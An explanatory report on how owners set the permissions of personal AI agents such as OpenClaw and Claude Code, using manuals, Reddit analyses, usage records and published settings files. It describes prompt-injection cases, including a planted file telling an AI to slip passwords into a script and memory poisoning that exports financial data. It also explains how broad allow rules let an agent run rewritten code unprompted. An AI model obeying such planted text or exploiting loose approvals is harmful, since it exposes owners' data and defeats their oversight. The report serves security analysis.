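# How ordinary users configure personal AI agents, and why

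## What a personal agent is and what its owner can set

A personal agent is a program built on a language model that acts for one person across that person's files, accounts and messages. Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, in November 2025. It was first called Clawdbot, then Moltbot. It runs on a computer its owner controls and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can read files and mail, browse the web, send messages and run commands. According to *Case Study* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), much of OpenClaw's popularity comes from how easily it does all this straight after installation. The owner decides how much of this the agent may do without being asked.

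Why owners end up with the permissions they do is an open question, with at least four possible answers. They may keep the software's defaults, or give in after being asked repeatedly. They may misjudge the risks, or they may have weighed the risks against the time saved and accepted them. Telling these explanations apart requires first knowing what the settings are and what each one does.

### From a chat message to an action

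Everything passes through the gateway, a process that runs continuously on the owner's machine or on a server. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, the gateway holds the connections to all the chat apps, and the owner's control panel and any paired devices also connect to it. A paired phone or second computer can give the agent access to its camera or location, or let the agent run commands on it.

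*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an owner who asks an agent for a summary of recent conversations and a to-do list. The gateway receives the message, checks that the sender may talk to the agent and finds the stored conversation the message belongs to. It combines the message with that history, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools, then sends everything to a language model. The model typically runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, so the contents of private messages and files can leave the machine the gateway runs on.

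The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, which is a function with a fixed name and inputs. The `exec` tool runs a command, `browser` operates a web browser, and `message` sends a message. The gateway checks the request against the owner's settings, carries it out and returns the result to the model, which may then request another tool. When the model replies, the gateway posts the reply in the chat.

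OpenClaw can send a message or delete a file because it misunderstood a request, whereas a chatbot's misunderstanding produces a bad answer that has no effect until a person acts on it. Jin and colleagues point out that OpenClaw, unlike a chatbot, also keeps its conversations and working files, so a wrong fact or a planted instruction can affect the agent's actions long after the exchange that introduced it.

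### What the owner decides

The accounts an owner gives the agent limit what it can access. An agent using the owner's mailbox can answer mail as the owner, while one with its own mailbox sees only what people send there. IMDA recommends accounts that exist solely for the agent, and advises individuals to keep it away from financial transactions and sensitive personal data. IMDA acknowledges that this advice involves a tradeoff, since a personal assistant needs broad access to be helpful.

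The choice of machine matters because OpenClaw inherits the privileges of the user account that installs it. On a family laptop, this can give it access to every document and login token the account can open. IMDA prefers that users run it on a dedicated device or a separate cloud machine.

The owner can also set who may message the agent. OpenClaw's security guide lists four policies for private messages. Under "pairing", an unknown sender receives a code that lasts an hour, and the agent ignores that person until the owner approves the request. "Allowlist" admits only people the owner has named, "open" admits anyone, and "disabled" admits nobody. For group chats, the owner can choose which groups to allow and have the agent respond only when someone mentions it. These settings control who can give the agent instructions, but they don't apply to a stranger's words that reach it inside an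 email or a web page.

A separate setting controls which computers can connect to the gateway. An ordinary installation accepts connections only from its own machine, according to OpenClaw's *Security*, although the ready-made container images accept them more widely. To reach the control panel from elsewhere, an owner can open the gateway to a home network or the internet. Anyone who then connects with a valid password can control the agent much as the owner does.

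A tool profile is a named set of abilities, and OpenClaw's configuration reference of May 2026 lists four. "Minimal" lets the agent report its own status and little else. "Messaging" adds sending messages and reading past conversations. "Coding" covers files, commands, web access, memory and scheduled jobs, and "full" removes the restriction. The profile takes effect before any approval prompt. According to OpenClaw's *Overview*, the gateway removes forbidden tools before it contacts the model, so the model never receives a description of them. An owner on the messaging profile sees no prompts about commands because the agent cannot ask to run them.

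A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the agent's commands can reach. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes the standard version, in which commands run in a container that has no network connection and cannot alter its own system files. A malicious script inside it would have trouble sending anything out. Commands in the sandbox also cannot reach the owner's folders by default, so an owner who wants the agent to organise those folders must first grant access to them. IMDA cautions that containers share parts of the underlying system and that attackers can sometimes escape them.

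Owners can also add skills and plugins. A skill is a file of written instructions that OpenClaw loads into the model's prompt, and a plugin is code that runs inside the gateway. Both can come from ClawHub, a public marketplace. IMDA reports that the security firm Koi found 341 malicious skills there on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. Adding a skill can also loosen other settings. On paired devices, an optional feature automatically approves any program that a known skill refers to. A person who turns it on and later installs a skill for downloading videos may therefore grant command permissions without seeing an approval request.

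### How command approval works

Running commands is the broadest of these powers, since a command can do nearly anything the user account can. OpenClaw offers five modes for it. How they treat a command depends on whether it matches an allow rule, a saved permission that lets matching actions run without a prompt. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* describes them as follows.

| Mode | Command matches an allow rule | Command matches no rule |
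|---|---|---|
| deny | OpenClaw blocks it | OpenClaw blocks it |
| allowlist | It runs | OpenClaw refuses it without a prompt |
| ask | It runs | The owner gets an approval prompt |
| auto | It runs | An automatic reviewer allows it once, refuses it or passes it to the owner |
| full | It runs | It runs |

The last of these, which is the default on an ordinary installation, is OpenClaw's version of bypass mode.

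OpenClaw keeps the approval policy in two records. One is in its general settings and holds what the owner has requested for the agent. The other belongs to the computer that will run the commands. This second record was a small separate file in July 2026 and has since moved into a database. OpenClaw enforces whichever is stricter. If the general settings are set to "full" but the machine's record requires a prompt for anything without an allow rule, the prompts continue, which may confuse an owner who edited only one of the two. To stop the prompts, the owner has to loosen both, which a preset called "yolo" does in one step. However, a session with full permissions on the gateway's own machine can skip the machine's record.

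The owner can answer an approval prompt in the control panel or a phone app, or reply in the chat with a short command to allow the action once, allow it always or refuse it. By default, a pending request expires after 30 minutes, according to the advanced part of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*. If the request expires, or if no app or chat can display the prompt, a fallback setting applies, which blocks the command unless the owner has changed it.

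The main part of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* gives two alternatives. A fallback of "allowlist" runs the command if an allow rule covers it, which matters mainly for owners who have asked for a prompt on every command, even those covered by a rule. A fallback of "full" adds no further limit to the policy already in force, so a command that needs an allow rule still needs one. Requests from scheduled jobs appear only in the control panel and the apps, never in a chat, and OpenClaw refuses them at once if neither the control panel nor an app is connected. If an owner sets a nightly job to "ask" mode and closes the control panel and apps before bed, any command without a permission will not run.

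### A script that tidies a folder

Suppose the owner texts, "Tidy my Downloads folder." The agent has the coding profile and no sandbox. It writes a short Python program, `tidy.py`, that sorts files by type and deletes duplicates, then requests the command `python3 tidy.py`.

In "deny" mode the command does not run. The agent may still change things in the folder, because its tools for writing and editing files do not go through command approval, and an owner who wants to prevent that has to remove those tools too. In "allowlist" mode the command runs only if the owner has saved a rule that matches it. Otherwise OpenClaw refuses it without asking the owner. In "auto" mode the reviewer may let the script run once, refuse and tell the agent why, or ask the owner. In "full" mode the script runs immediately, and the owner learns of any mistake from the state of the folder.

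On a Mac, the prompt in "ask" mode shows the command and the folder, with the location of the Python program under a "details" heading. It doesn't show what `tidy.py` does, so the owner has to open the file to find out. If the script changes between the approval and the run, OpenClaw refuses to run it, so the owner can be fairly sure that only the version that existed at approval will run.

The owner can also choose to always allow the command. In current versions, this saves a rule that applies only to the exact command `python3 tidy.py` in that folder. OpenClaw's description of the rule doesn't mention the script's contents, so it seems an agent with file tools could later rewrite `tidy.py` and run the new version under the old permission.

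A rule that the owner writes by hand can be far broader. An entry that names only `python3`, with no limit on what follows, matches `python3 tidy.py` and also `python3` followed by any other script on the machine. Python is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever instructions it receives, and the agent can write those instructions itself. They can delete files, read saved passwords and upload them to a website, or start other programs, including ones the owner never wrote a rule for. Permanently allowing `python3` is therefore close to choosing "full" mode, though it looks like a minor entry in a list of permissions.

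OpenClaw has partial remedies. The owner can add a pattern that limits the rule to one script name, which works only if there is no broader rule for `python3`. An optional strict setting forces a review when the agent passes code directly on the command line, as in `python3 -c` followed by the code, but the agent can still save the same code to a file and run the file. By contrast, OpenClaw lets `wc`, which counts words, run in "allowlist" mode with no rule at all, as long as it works only on text that another command feeds it and opens no files. How much an allow rule permits depends almost entirely on the program it names, and a person has to know what that program can do to judge the rule.

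### Planted instructions and plain mistakes

One reason settings matter is that an attacker can use prompt injection, which is text planted in a page, email or file that the agent mistakes for instructions. Even an owner who is the only person able to message the agent may be exposed, because the agent reads things other people wrote. A document in the Downloads folder might contain a line telling any AI system that reads it to copy the owner's password file into its next script. If the model complied, the approval prompt in "ask" mode would still read `python3 tidy.py`, which would not reveal that the script contained the passwords.

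Newer models resist such text much better than older ones. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a crowdsourced test from 2026 with 272,000 attacks across 41 agent scenarios, in which 0.5% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Later models have since overtaken both. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the figures leave out harm that a user could have spotted. Even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who sends 200 emails, which costs almost nothing, can expect about one to succeed. Attackers who adapt to a particular defence have reached success rates above 80% against the best defences available.

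Planted text can take effect later. IMDA describes two instructions that enter the agent's long-term memory on separate occasions. The first is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and the second is to export any such collection to an outside backup location. Either could pass for an ordinary preference, but with both in memory, the agent sends the owner's financial data to a stranger the next time the owner asks for a financial report.

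An agent can cause harm by mistake, without an attacker. It might delete files when the owner asked it to "tidy" a folder and only wanted them sorted, or treat two files as duplicates because they have the same name. IMDA suggests that anyone deploying OpenClaw test it by asking it to clean up a folder and checking that it shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting anything. It also recommends enforcing the approval step through the system's own controls, because an agent can lose track of a written instruction to ask first.

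The settings differ in which of these dangers they address. Restricting who may message the agent keeps strangers from commanding it but doesn't help when the agent misreads its owner. A sandbox limits the damage in both cases. Approval prompts can catch either problem, but only if the person answering can recognise a bad command and is still paying attention.

### One trusted owner

OpenClaw's developers designed each gateway for one trusted owner. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* now also covers a team whose members trust one another, but each gateway is still a single zone of trust and does not protect the people in it from each other. Everyone who can message an agent can use the powers the owner gave it. For example, if a couple adds a lodger to the group chat where they instruct their agent, and the agent's group settings admit the lodger, the lodger can ask it for anything it can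 reach. People who do not trust each other need separate gateways, preferably on separate machines.

The developers describe approval prompts as guardrails for the owner's intentions and advise anyone who needs a strong boundary to use sandboxes and separate machines. They regard running commands without prompts as a deliberate choice for a trusted owner. They close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox. In effect, the owner bears responsibility for any harm a planted instruction does within the permissions the owner granted.

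That division of responsibility is reasonable if the owner knows what they granted. IMDA says users should accept the risk intentionally, not by overlooking default settings.

### Ordinary users and the evidence about them

OpenClaw's developers name developers, power users and teams as their audience. Ordinary users, who partly overlap with that audience, are people who run a personal agent for their own affairs and don't write or secure software for a living. Some are hobbyists who are comfortable following a command-line guide. Others had a friend, a relative or a paid installer take them through the setup, so the person who chose the settings may not be the one who bears the consequences. Non-programmers may use the agent through chat every day without trouble but be unable to judge whether the command `python3 tidy.py` is safe.

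OpenClaw's manuals show what these people can set, but evidence of what they actually choose has to come from other sources, each of which misses something. Telemetry, the usage records that a program sends back to its maker, covers the behaviour of very large numbers of people but seldom their reasons. The richest telemetry also comes from coding agents, whose users are mostly programmers. Settings files published online show exact choices, but the people who publish them are unusual, and a copy of OpenClaw's general settings omits the machine's own policy, which may be stricter. Forum posts give reasons, but mostly from enthusiasts and people for whom something went badly wrong.

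Experiments can measure the effect of changing one thing, such as the default, but usually with participants whose own files aren't at risk. Surveys are the easiest way to reach non-programmers, but they rely on respondents knowing how they have configured their agents. Findings about programmers probably apply to non-programmers best when a decision takes no expertise, such as whether to read the tenth approval prompt in a row, and worst when it depends on understanding the command the agent wants to run.

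## What has been observed of users' settings

No one has published a count of the permissions that owners choose for OpenClaw or for Hermes Agent, another open-source personal agent. Internet scans come closest. *ASTELD* (2026) cites checks from late March 2026 that found about 500,000 OpenClaw instances facing the internet, but detecting a reachable gateway doesn't reveal which tool profile or approval mode its owner picked.

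Most research on OpenClaw's users has not examined their settings. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students spent 25 to 30 minutes giving OpenClaw tasks, but the researchers had already limited its access to folders of invented documents and a test email account. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) lists seven kinds of risk, drawn from vulnerability databases, security research, user feedback and reported incidents.

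*Survey reveals where most of you draw the line* (Horne, 2026) reports an Android Authority poll that asked readers whether they would give a language model full access to their computer. According to a machine-written summary by ClawBeat, 43% refused on security grounds, 27% weren't interested, 25% would agree only with strong security in place, and fewer than 4% had no worries. Readers chose whether to answer, and many of those who refused have presumably never installed an agent, so the poll gives little idea of what agent owners do.

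That leaves what OpenClaw users write on Reddit, the usage records of a coding agent, and settings files that programmers have put online.

### What OpenClaw users write about

For *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched Reddit for posts and comments written between 31 January and 26 April 2026 that mentioned OpenClaw or either of its earlier names. They found 1.1 million items, nearly all comments. A language model then discarded those that had too little detail to judge or did not describe the author's own experience, which left about 187,000. In a trial on 50 posts, this screen caught 78% of the first-person accounts that human readers identified. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, coded the remaining items in more detail and produced a usable set of labels for 73,093 posts.

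For each post, the model picked one excerpt and named the main value at stake from a list of 21, such as privacy, affordability and autonomy. It also recorded which part of the agent the excerpt concerned and whether the value was "met". A value counted as met if the poster described it as supported, and as not met if the poster described it as undermined, only felt it was threatened, or wanted something the agent didn't offer.

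Autonomy and dependability came up most often, each in about a fifth of the posts, followed by affordability. The researchers sorted the 21 values into six groups.

| Value group | What it covers | Share of posts in which the value was met |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous operation | The user's own goals and peace of mind while the agent acts | 77.3% |
| Reviewability | Seeing, approving and answering for what the agent does | 53.9% |
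| Affordable operation | The money and computing resources the agent consumes | 47.9% |
| Dependable operation | Whether the agent works and can be repaired | 46.9% |
| Bounded reach | What the agent may access, and who controls that | 44.4% |
| Equitable access | Who is able to use the agent at all | 42.8% |

When the posts about bounded reach mentioned a consequence, the most common was exposure to risk. The excerpts that the researchers read closely described access the user had granted and seldom mentioned damage that followed, so the 44.4% for bounded reach does not mean that most of these authors had suffered a leak or a break-in. One author, weighing a business use, was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". Only about a tenth of all the posts concerned reach, and far more people wrote about whether the agent worked and what it cost.

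Differences in subject matter do not explain the gap between autonomy and reach. People who write about reach may tend to discuss more troublesome parts of the software, so Ma and colleagues calculated the rate each group would have if its posts were met as often as other posts about the same parts of the agent. Autonomous operation was 17.0 percentage points above its expected rate, and bounded reach was 10.8 points below.

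The labels are accurate enough that the difference between 77% and 44% is probably real, but the difference between 44.4% and 42.8% could easily be noise. Six people reviewed a sample of 400 posts, and the model's labels matched their decisions 94% of the time on the value at stake and 99% on whether it was met. These figures somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the reviewers saw its labels before making their own decisions and the coding rules were partly based on the same 400 posts. Labels for rarely mentioned values were less reliable.

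### Wider reach, set early

The counts give little information about settings themselves, so one of the researchers drew 20 excerpts at random from each of twelve combinations of value group and outcome, read all 240, and sorted them into themes.

In the posts about autonomy, users kept giving the agent more access. One person with no coding knowledge wanted OpenClaw to open programs and search the web by itself. Another was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. However, the excerpts came from posts in which the author described finished work or saved time, and in more than nine out of ten such posts the value of autonomy was met. People pleased with what their agent can do are most likely to give it more to do. The excerpts show that some users widen access without anything having gone wrong, but not how many do so or how many later take access away.

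In the posts about reach, users described access they had set when they installed the agent. One ran OpenClaw on a rented cloud server to keep it away from personal files. Another created a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer, for each agent. A third planned to use models running on local hardware for anything internal. The users described agents doing useful work within these limits.

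These two patterns are compatible, since one person can put the agent on a separate machine on the first day and then spend months connecting accounts to it. But Ma and colleagues could not follow individuals from post to post, so the cautious installers and the people who gave their agents debit cards may be different people.

A post also records what the user believes about a setting. One user warned that OpenClaw's default configuration leaves the gateway open to anyone who finds its address. That describes the container images but not an ordinary installation, so the warning may have been correct for that user's setup but not for most readers'.

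### Gates, records and requests

Users complained about approval prompts that asked again about a step they had already approved, or that appeared somewhere they couldn't answer. One Mac Mini owner wanted to know how to stop the agent requesting permission for things they had just told it to do, and thought the interruptions meant they had set something up wrong. Another user ran OpenClaw on a machine with no screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open elsewhere to authorise each step. A third found that a prompt had stalled a job even though the action was already on the allowed list.

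Based on such posts, Ma and colleagues distinguish three kinds of control that researchers often lump together as "human oversight". A gate is a boundary that the user sets once, in advance, and holds without anyone watching. A record is what the user reads afterwards to check the work. A request needs an answer from the user while the agent is still working. In their reading, gates and records keep the user in charge while taking little time, and requests make supervision time-consuming.

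In OpenClaw, a tool profile or a sandbox is a gate, the saved history of a conversation can serve as a record, and an approval prompt is a request. An allow rule turns a future request into a gate, because the owner answers once for all matching actions. The categories sometimes overlap. One user who delegated outreach emails kept a standing rule that "nothing sends without a human", which the researchers treat as a gate although somebody still has to approve each batch. The rule seems to have been bearable because it required only one decision from the user, at a predictable moment.

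The larger counts support part of this account. In 1,914 posts, the main consequence the user reported was the effort of watching and managing the agent. The value at stake was met in only 29.4% of these posts, and in under half of them in each of the six groups. But the value was met in 67.7% of posts about approval gates, confirmation prompts and other points where a person can step in, compared with 54.6% of posts overall, so the counts do not show that OpenClaw users dislike being consulted. The coding put gates and requests into a single category, so the counts also cannot confirm that requests alone cause the annoyance. That claim rests on the excerpts one researcher read.

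All these percentages are shares of posts, and one enthusiast may have written dozens of them. The posters were early adopters writing in the first months after OpenClaw became public. Some may have been promoting a product, since two of the 24 excerpts that the researchers present as typical recommend the same one, Run Lobster, in much the same style. People who installed the agent, left the settings alone and never wrote about it are missing, and they could well be the majority.

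### Claude Code's usage records

Usage records also include users who never describe their settings. The best published figures concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads and edits a project's files and runs commands on the user's machine. In June 2026 it still asked for approval by default before taking actions such as running an unfamiliar command. Users could loosen this requirement by saving allow rules or starting it in bypass mode.

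Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, the kind that OpenClaw's `exec` tool runs. It adds that 5% allow any shell command outright and "another 43%" have rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which in effect also allow any shell command, as the `python3` example showed.

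Those two smaller figures could be shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. On the first reading, 48% of active users had a rule that lets Claude Code run whatever it writes. On the second, about 24% did. The first reading fits the wording a little better, but it requires that 97% of the users who wrote rules included at least one this broad. Anthropic adds that "that share" was growing by roughly five points every five weeks, without making clear which share it means.

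By a broader measure, some 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This group includes people who turned off every prompt, people who tried bypass mode once and went back, and people who only told Claude Code to stop asking about one harmless command that lists files. The figure is best read as the share of users who had at some point chosen to see fewer prompts.

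The third figure is that 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. It measures current behaviour better than the other two because it counts what people did in each session. But heavy users contribute many sessions, so the share of people who habitually work this way could be well below a quarter. The figure also excludes automated runs.

Anthropic published these numbers to justify changing the default, alongside evidence that people approve 97% of prompts and that paid testers missed most planted dangerous commands. It therefore had reason to choose figures that made manual approval look bad. But only Anthropic could have collected these counts, and nothing suggests they are wrong. They describe users before the change. Since 14 August, new sessions on the main individual and team plans start with an automatic reviewer unless the user has set another default, and in that mode Claude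 Code ignores allow rules broad enough to run anything. An overly broad rule that someone saved in the spring may still be in the file but have no effect until they switch modes.

An earlier Anthropic study found that new users let about 20% of their sessions run with every action approved automatically, while experienced users did so in more than 40% (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*). Anthropic describes this as a gradual build-up of trust but concedes that part of the rise may come from people adjusting the product to preferences they already had (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026). The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, grouped by how long they had used the tool. People who disliked giving an agent so much freedom may have stopped using it, which would leave them out of the experienced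 group.

### Settings files that programmers published

UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and counted the permissions in them. Each file records what Claude Code may do in one project without asking. Users typed in some of these rules themselves, and Claude Code proposed others after the user had approved similar actions several times. The files do not show which rules are which.

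| Rule in the file | What it lets Claude Code do unasked | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | Search for files, and run other commands on the results | 29.0% |
| `rm` | Delete any file the user could delete | 22.2% |
| `curl` | Download from or upload to any web address | 21.3% |
| `git push` | Send changes to a shared online copy of the code | 19.7% |
| `python` or `python3` | Run any Python program | 14.5% |
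| `node` | Run any JavaScript program | 14.4% |
| `bash` | Open a shell and run any command | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule, which forbids an action outright. People used the settings almost entirely to permit things.

UpGuard claimed in the headline of its February 2026 announcement of the research that one in five developers give coding agents "unrestricted workstation access". The finding behind the headline concerns file deletion, so the one in five is evidently the 22.2% of files that allow `rm`. An agent with that permission can do serious damage, but the rule does not let it read mail or install software. If "unrestricted" means that the user knowingly gave the agent shell access, the right figure is 2.6%.

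The headline figure may still underestimate what an agent could do. Rules allowing Python, Node or `bash` each permit arbitrary commands. UpGuard doesn't give the overlap between them, so the share of files with at least one such rule is between 14.5% and 31.5%. UpGuard also notes that `find`, which most people think of as a search tool, has an option to run any other command on whatever it finds. Counting `find`, at least 29% of the files granted something close to full access. The programmers who allowed `find` probably meant to allow searching, so the number of people who understood and wanted the permissions in their settings files could be much smaller than the number who granted them.

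The sample could bias the results in either direction. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), this file is for personal overrides and saved approvals and isn't meant to be published. Programmers who published theirs had skipped a routine precaution, and they may also be less careful than average about permissions. But programmers who always work in bypass mode get no prompts and so save few approvals, which would keep the most permissive users out of the counts. The 1.1% figure for deny rules may be too low because Claude Code also reads a user-wide settings file and a shared project file, and a deny rule in either one overrides an allow rule in the file UpGuard collected. UpGuard also writes of 4,101 "users" who allowed `rm`, but it counted files, and one programmer can publish several.

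Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, found something similar in a separate sample. Of 6,145 agent configuration files in public repositories, 31 (about 0.5%) declared any limit on permissions, compared with 33% of the files that automate building and testing in the same collection. Madatha calls the permissions result only indicative, because the program that searched for limits was fragile. The sample also mixes settings files with written instructions, where few people would think to state a permission.

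In the same study, 58% of the agent files had been saved, or "committed", to the project's shared history once and never revised there, which resembles how the Reddit users fixed access at installation. But half the files were no more than about four months old, and a programmer can change a local copy without committing it. A larger public collection, *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026), contains 15,591 configuration items from 4,738 repositories and could support better estimates, though it covers five coding tools and no personal agent.

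### Where the counts differ

Anthropic found that 43% of the people it counted had interpreter rules, while UpGuard found such rules in 14.5% of files for Python and 14.4% for Node. Part of the difference is that a person may have granted the rule in any of their projects, while each of UpGuard's files covers one project. Timing also matters, because UpGuard published in January and Anthropic's figures are for June. If the growth of a point a week applied to interpreter rules and held steady, the June figure would correspond to a little over 20% in January, within the range that UpGuard's numbers allow. The two sources are compatible, but too loosely matched for either to confirm the other's exact level.

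OpenAI has seen the same habit among users of Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of users in the company's internal traffic had allowed every command beginning with `python`, but gives no percentage. It also describes one settings file that permanently allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no prompts. Because the traffic was internal to OpenAI, these users were presumably better placed than most to know what a Python command can do.

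*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 80 of them (28%), the action had been approved automatically, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that did not make the effect clear. The 28% can't be meaningfully compared with the similar share of Claude Code sessions that began in bypass mode (25%), because the reports cover several agents, people choose which accidents to write up, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without an accident.

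### How far this describes people who don't program

Almost every number about actual settings comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people. Software and mathematical occupations form the largest group, but Anthropic doesn't report the group's share, and it could infer occupation from session content only about 70% of the time. Most Claude Code users are probably programmers, but business and finance, design and management are also well represented, and management, sales and legal work are the fastest-growing occupations outside software. Anthropic has not broken down its settings figures by occupation, which would be the most direct way to learn whether lawyers and software engineers configure the same agent differently.

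Anyone can click "don't ask again", so non-programmers may well do it about as often as programmers. People who know little about commands may be less likely to write an interpreter rule by hand, but they can still accept a broad rule that the agent proposes.

The difference in default settings is a bigger obstacle to applying Anthropic's figures to OpenClaw users. In June 2026, Claude Code had prompts on by default and users had to act to turn them off, so each of Anthropic's percentages counts people who acted. OpenClaw normally starts with command prompts off. An OpenClaw user whose agent runs every command without asking may have chosen this, as a Claude Code user in bypass mode did, or may never have opened the settings.

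## The view that default settings decide

If most OpenClaw owners never open the settings, OpenClaw's developers have in effect chosen those owners' permissions for them. Owners' opinions of the risks and their patience with approval prompts would then matter little, because most owners would never make a decision about permissions. On this view, loosening or tightening a default should change most new owners' permissions in the same direction.

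### Why people keep what they are given

Changing a default takes effort. An OpenClaw owner who wants approval prompts has to learn that they exist, find the right mode and switch it on. A default also looks like advice, since a newcomer may reasonably assume that the developers picked a value that suits most people. OpenClaw encouraged that assumption on its security page in late November 2026, describing the shipped settings as conservative and telling owners, "Run on those defaults and you are in good shape".

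Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, affects people who consider changing a default. They treat the default as their starting point, so they give more weight to what they would lose by changing it than to what they would gain. An owner whose agent already runs commands without asking may see approval prompts as a loss of convenience, while an owner who started with prompts may see turning them off as a loss of protection.

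In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published the best-known experiment on defaults. They asked people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. 42% chose to donate when the default was not to, 82% remained donors when the default was to donate, and 79% agreed to donate when there was no default. Changing the answer took a click, so effort can't explain much of the gap.

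An earlier experiment by Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse is closer to a software setting. They asked people who had finished an online health survey whether they wanted to be contacted about more surveys. When people had to tick a box to be contacted, about 48% ended up on the list, compared with about 96% when they had to tick a box to refuse.

Defaults also affect decisions about money. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan unless they declined. About 86% of the people hired after the change took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before, even though the earlier group had more time to sign up. Many of those hired after the change also stayed at the low savings rate the company had picked.

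In 2019 Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults, with about 74,000 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, enough to raise an option's share from a half to roughly three quarters. Effects varied widely between studies and were larger where people seemed to take the default as advice or as the status quo.

That average is probably too high, because journals publish striking results more readily than null ones (publication bias). In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 400 measurements of nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open, and found an average effect of about 0.43. Maximilian Maier and colleagues then corrected the same data for publication bias, and the average fell to 0.04, which is hard to distinguish from zero. But most nudges are not defaults, and the corrected evidence for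 the group that includes defaults was inconclusive. The results also varied enough that some nudges may still work well.

The retirement study is less open to this criticism because it used the records of a whole workforce and found a very large difference. Defaults can evidently have a strong effect, but none of these experiments shows how strong it is on an agent's settings. Unlike anyone in the experiments, some new OpenClaw owners found in March 2026 that the default stopped them from doing what they had come to do.

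### A week with the messaging profile

Until that month, a new OpenClaw installation started with broad tools for files and commands. OpenClaw's *feat(onboarding)!: default tools profile to messaging*, a recorded change to the program's code, gave new local installations the "messaging" profile instead, which has no file or command tools. The developers listed it among the "breaking" changes, those likely to disrupt people's use of the software. In their setup guide, they explained that owners would now have to opt in to broad tools. The change appears in the notes for release 2026.3.2 (OpenClaw, 2026).

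The new default took effect on 3 March, according to *When OpenClaw Learned to Say 'No'* (2026), an article from CoClaw, an independent site with guides for OpenClaw users. The article collects complaints from the next three days. When owners asked the agent to read a file or run a command, it explained how this might be done instead of doing it. In bug report 34810, an owner wrote that the agent had lost its tools for running commands and for reading and writing files, and could now only chat. In bug report 36968, the agent told its owner that it had no tool for reading a file in its own workspace. These symptoms are exactly what the messaging profile would cause. CoClaw writes to attract search traffic and doesn't count the complaints, so the scale of the reaction is unknown.

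The developers reversed the change within a week, in release 2026.3.7, according to OpenClaw's release notes. The stated aim of OpenClaw's *fix: default local onboarding tools profile to coding* was "restoring file/runtime tools for fresh local installs". The revised setup guide says the "coding" profile does this without forcing anyone to use the unrestricted "full" profile. The release notes entry credits one outside submission and mentions a second that overlapped with it.

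Neither change altered a profile already saved in an owner's settings. However, the 2026.3.2 setup program itself saved "messaging" there, and later versions cannot distinguish a value the program wrote from one the owner picked. People who installed OpenClaw that week therefore seem to have kept the restricted agent even after updating, until somebody told them about the setting. CoClaw (2026) later published a repair guide for machines in this state.

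Those owners would make a good test of the default view. If defaults decide, most of them should still have had the messaging profile months later, and most people who installed the following week should still have had "coding". Nobody has published that comparison, and the developers may lack the data to make it. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, a third-party review of OpenClaw's code, found no telemetry in the February version.

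### Commands, the sandbox and version 2.0

OpenClaw's "coding" profile lets the agent run commands, and by default it runs them in bypass mode. The May 2026 manual calls this "the default host behavior unless you tighten it explicitly". An owner who accepts both defaults gets an agent that can run anything their user account can, without asking for approval.

It is unclear when this began. According to the February code review, running a tool required human confirmation by default. The review cites a line of code for its claim about the network setting but not for this one. Either the developers loosened the default between February and May, or the review was wrong.

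The May manual prints a sample approvals file whose general entry is "deny", the strictest mode. Someone skimming the page could mistake that for the default, and someone who copied the file would end up with much tighter settings than OpenClaw's defaults.

The sandbox for untrusted code that version 2.0 added in August 2026 is also off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in The Register.

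In the same version, setup now stops before installing a gateway that other computers could reach without authentication, according to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026) and Pogorelec's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026). The February code already refused to start such a gateway without a password or token, so the change is smaller than it may sound. OpenClaw also now shows whether a paired phone has full or limited access, and limits it automatically when the connection to another machine is unencrypted.

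Most of the work on installation made it quicker. Setup looks for an AI subscription or model already on the computer, checks that it works and takes the owner straight to a first conversation. The owner can connect chat apps later. People who are asked fewer questions have fewer chances to think about permissions, so the defaults matter more.

In late November, OpenClaw's defaults for network access, private messages and group chats were still cautious. Its security page gives these three as its examples of conservative defaults. The description is fair for these three, although they restrict only what strangers can do.

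### Counting gateways on the open internet

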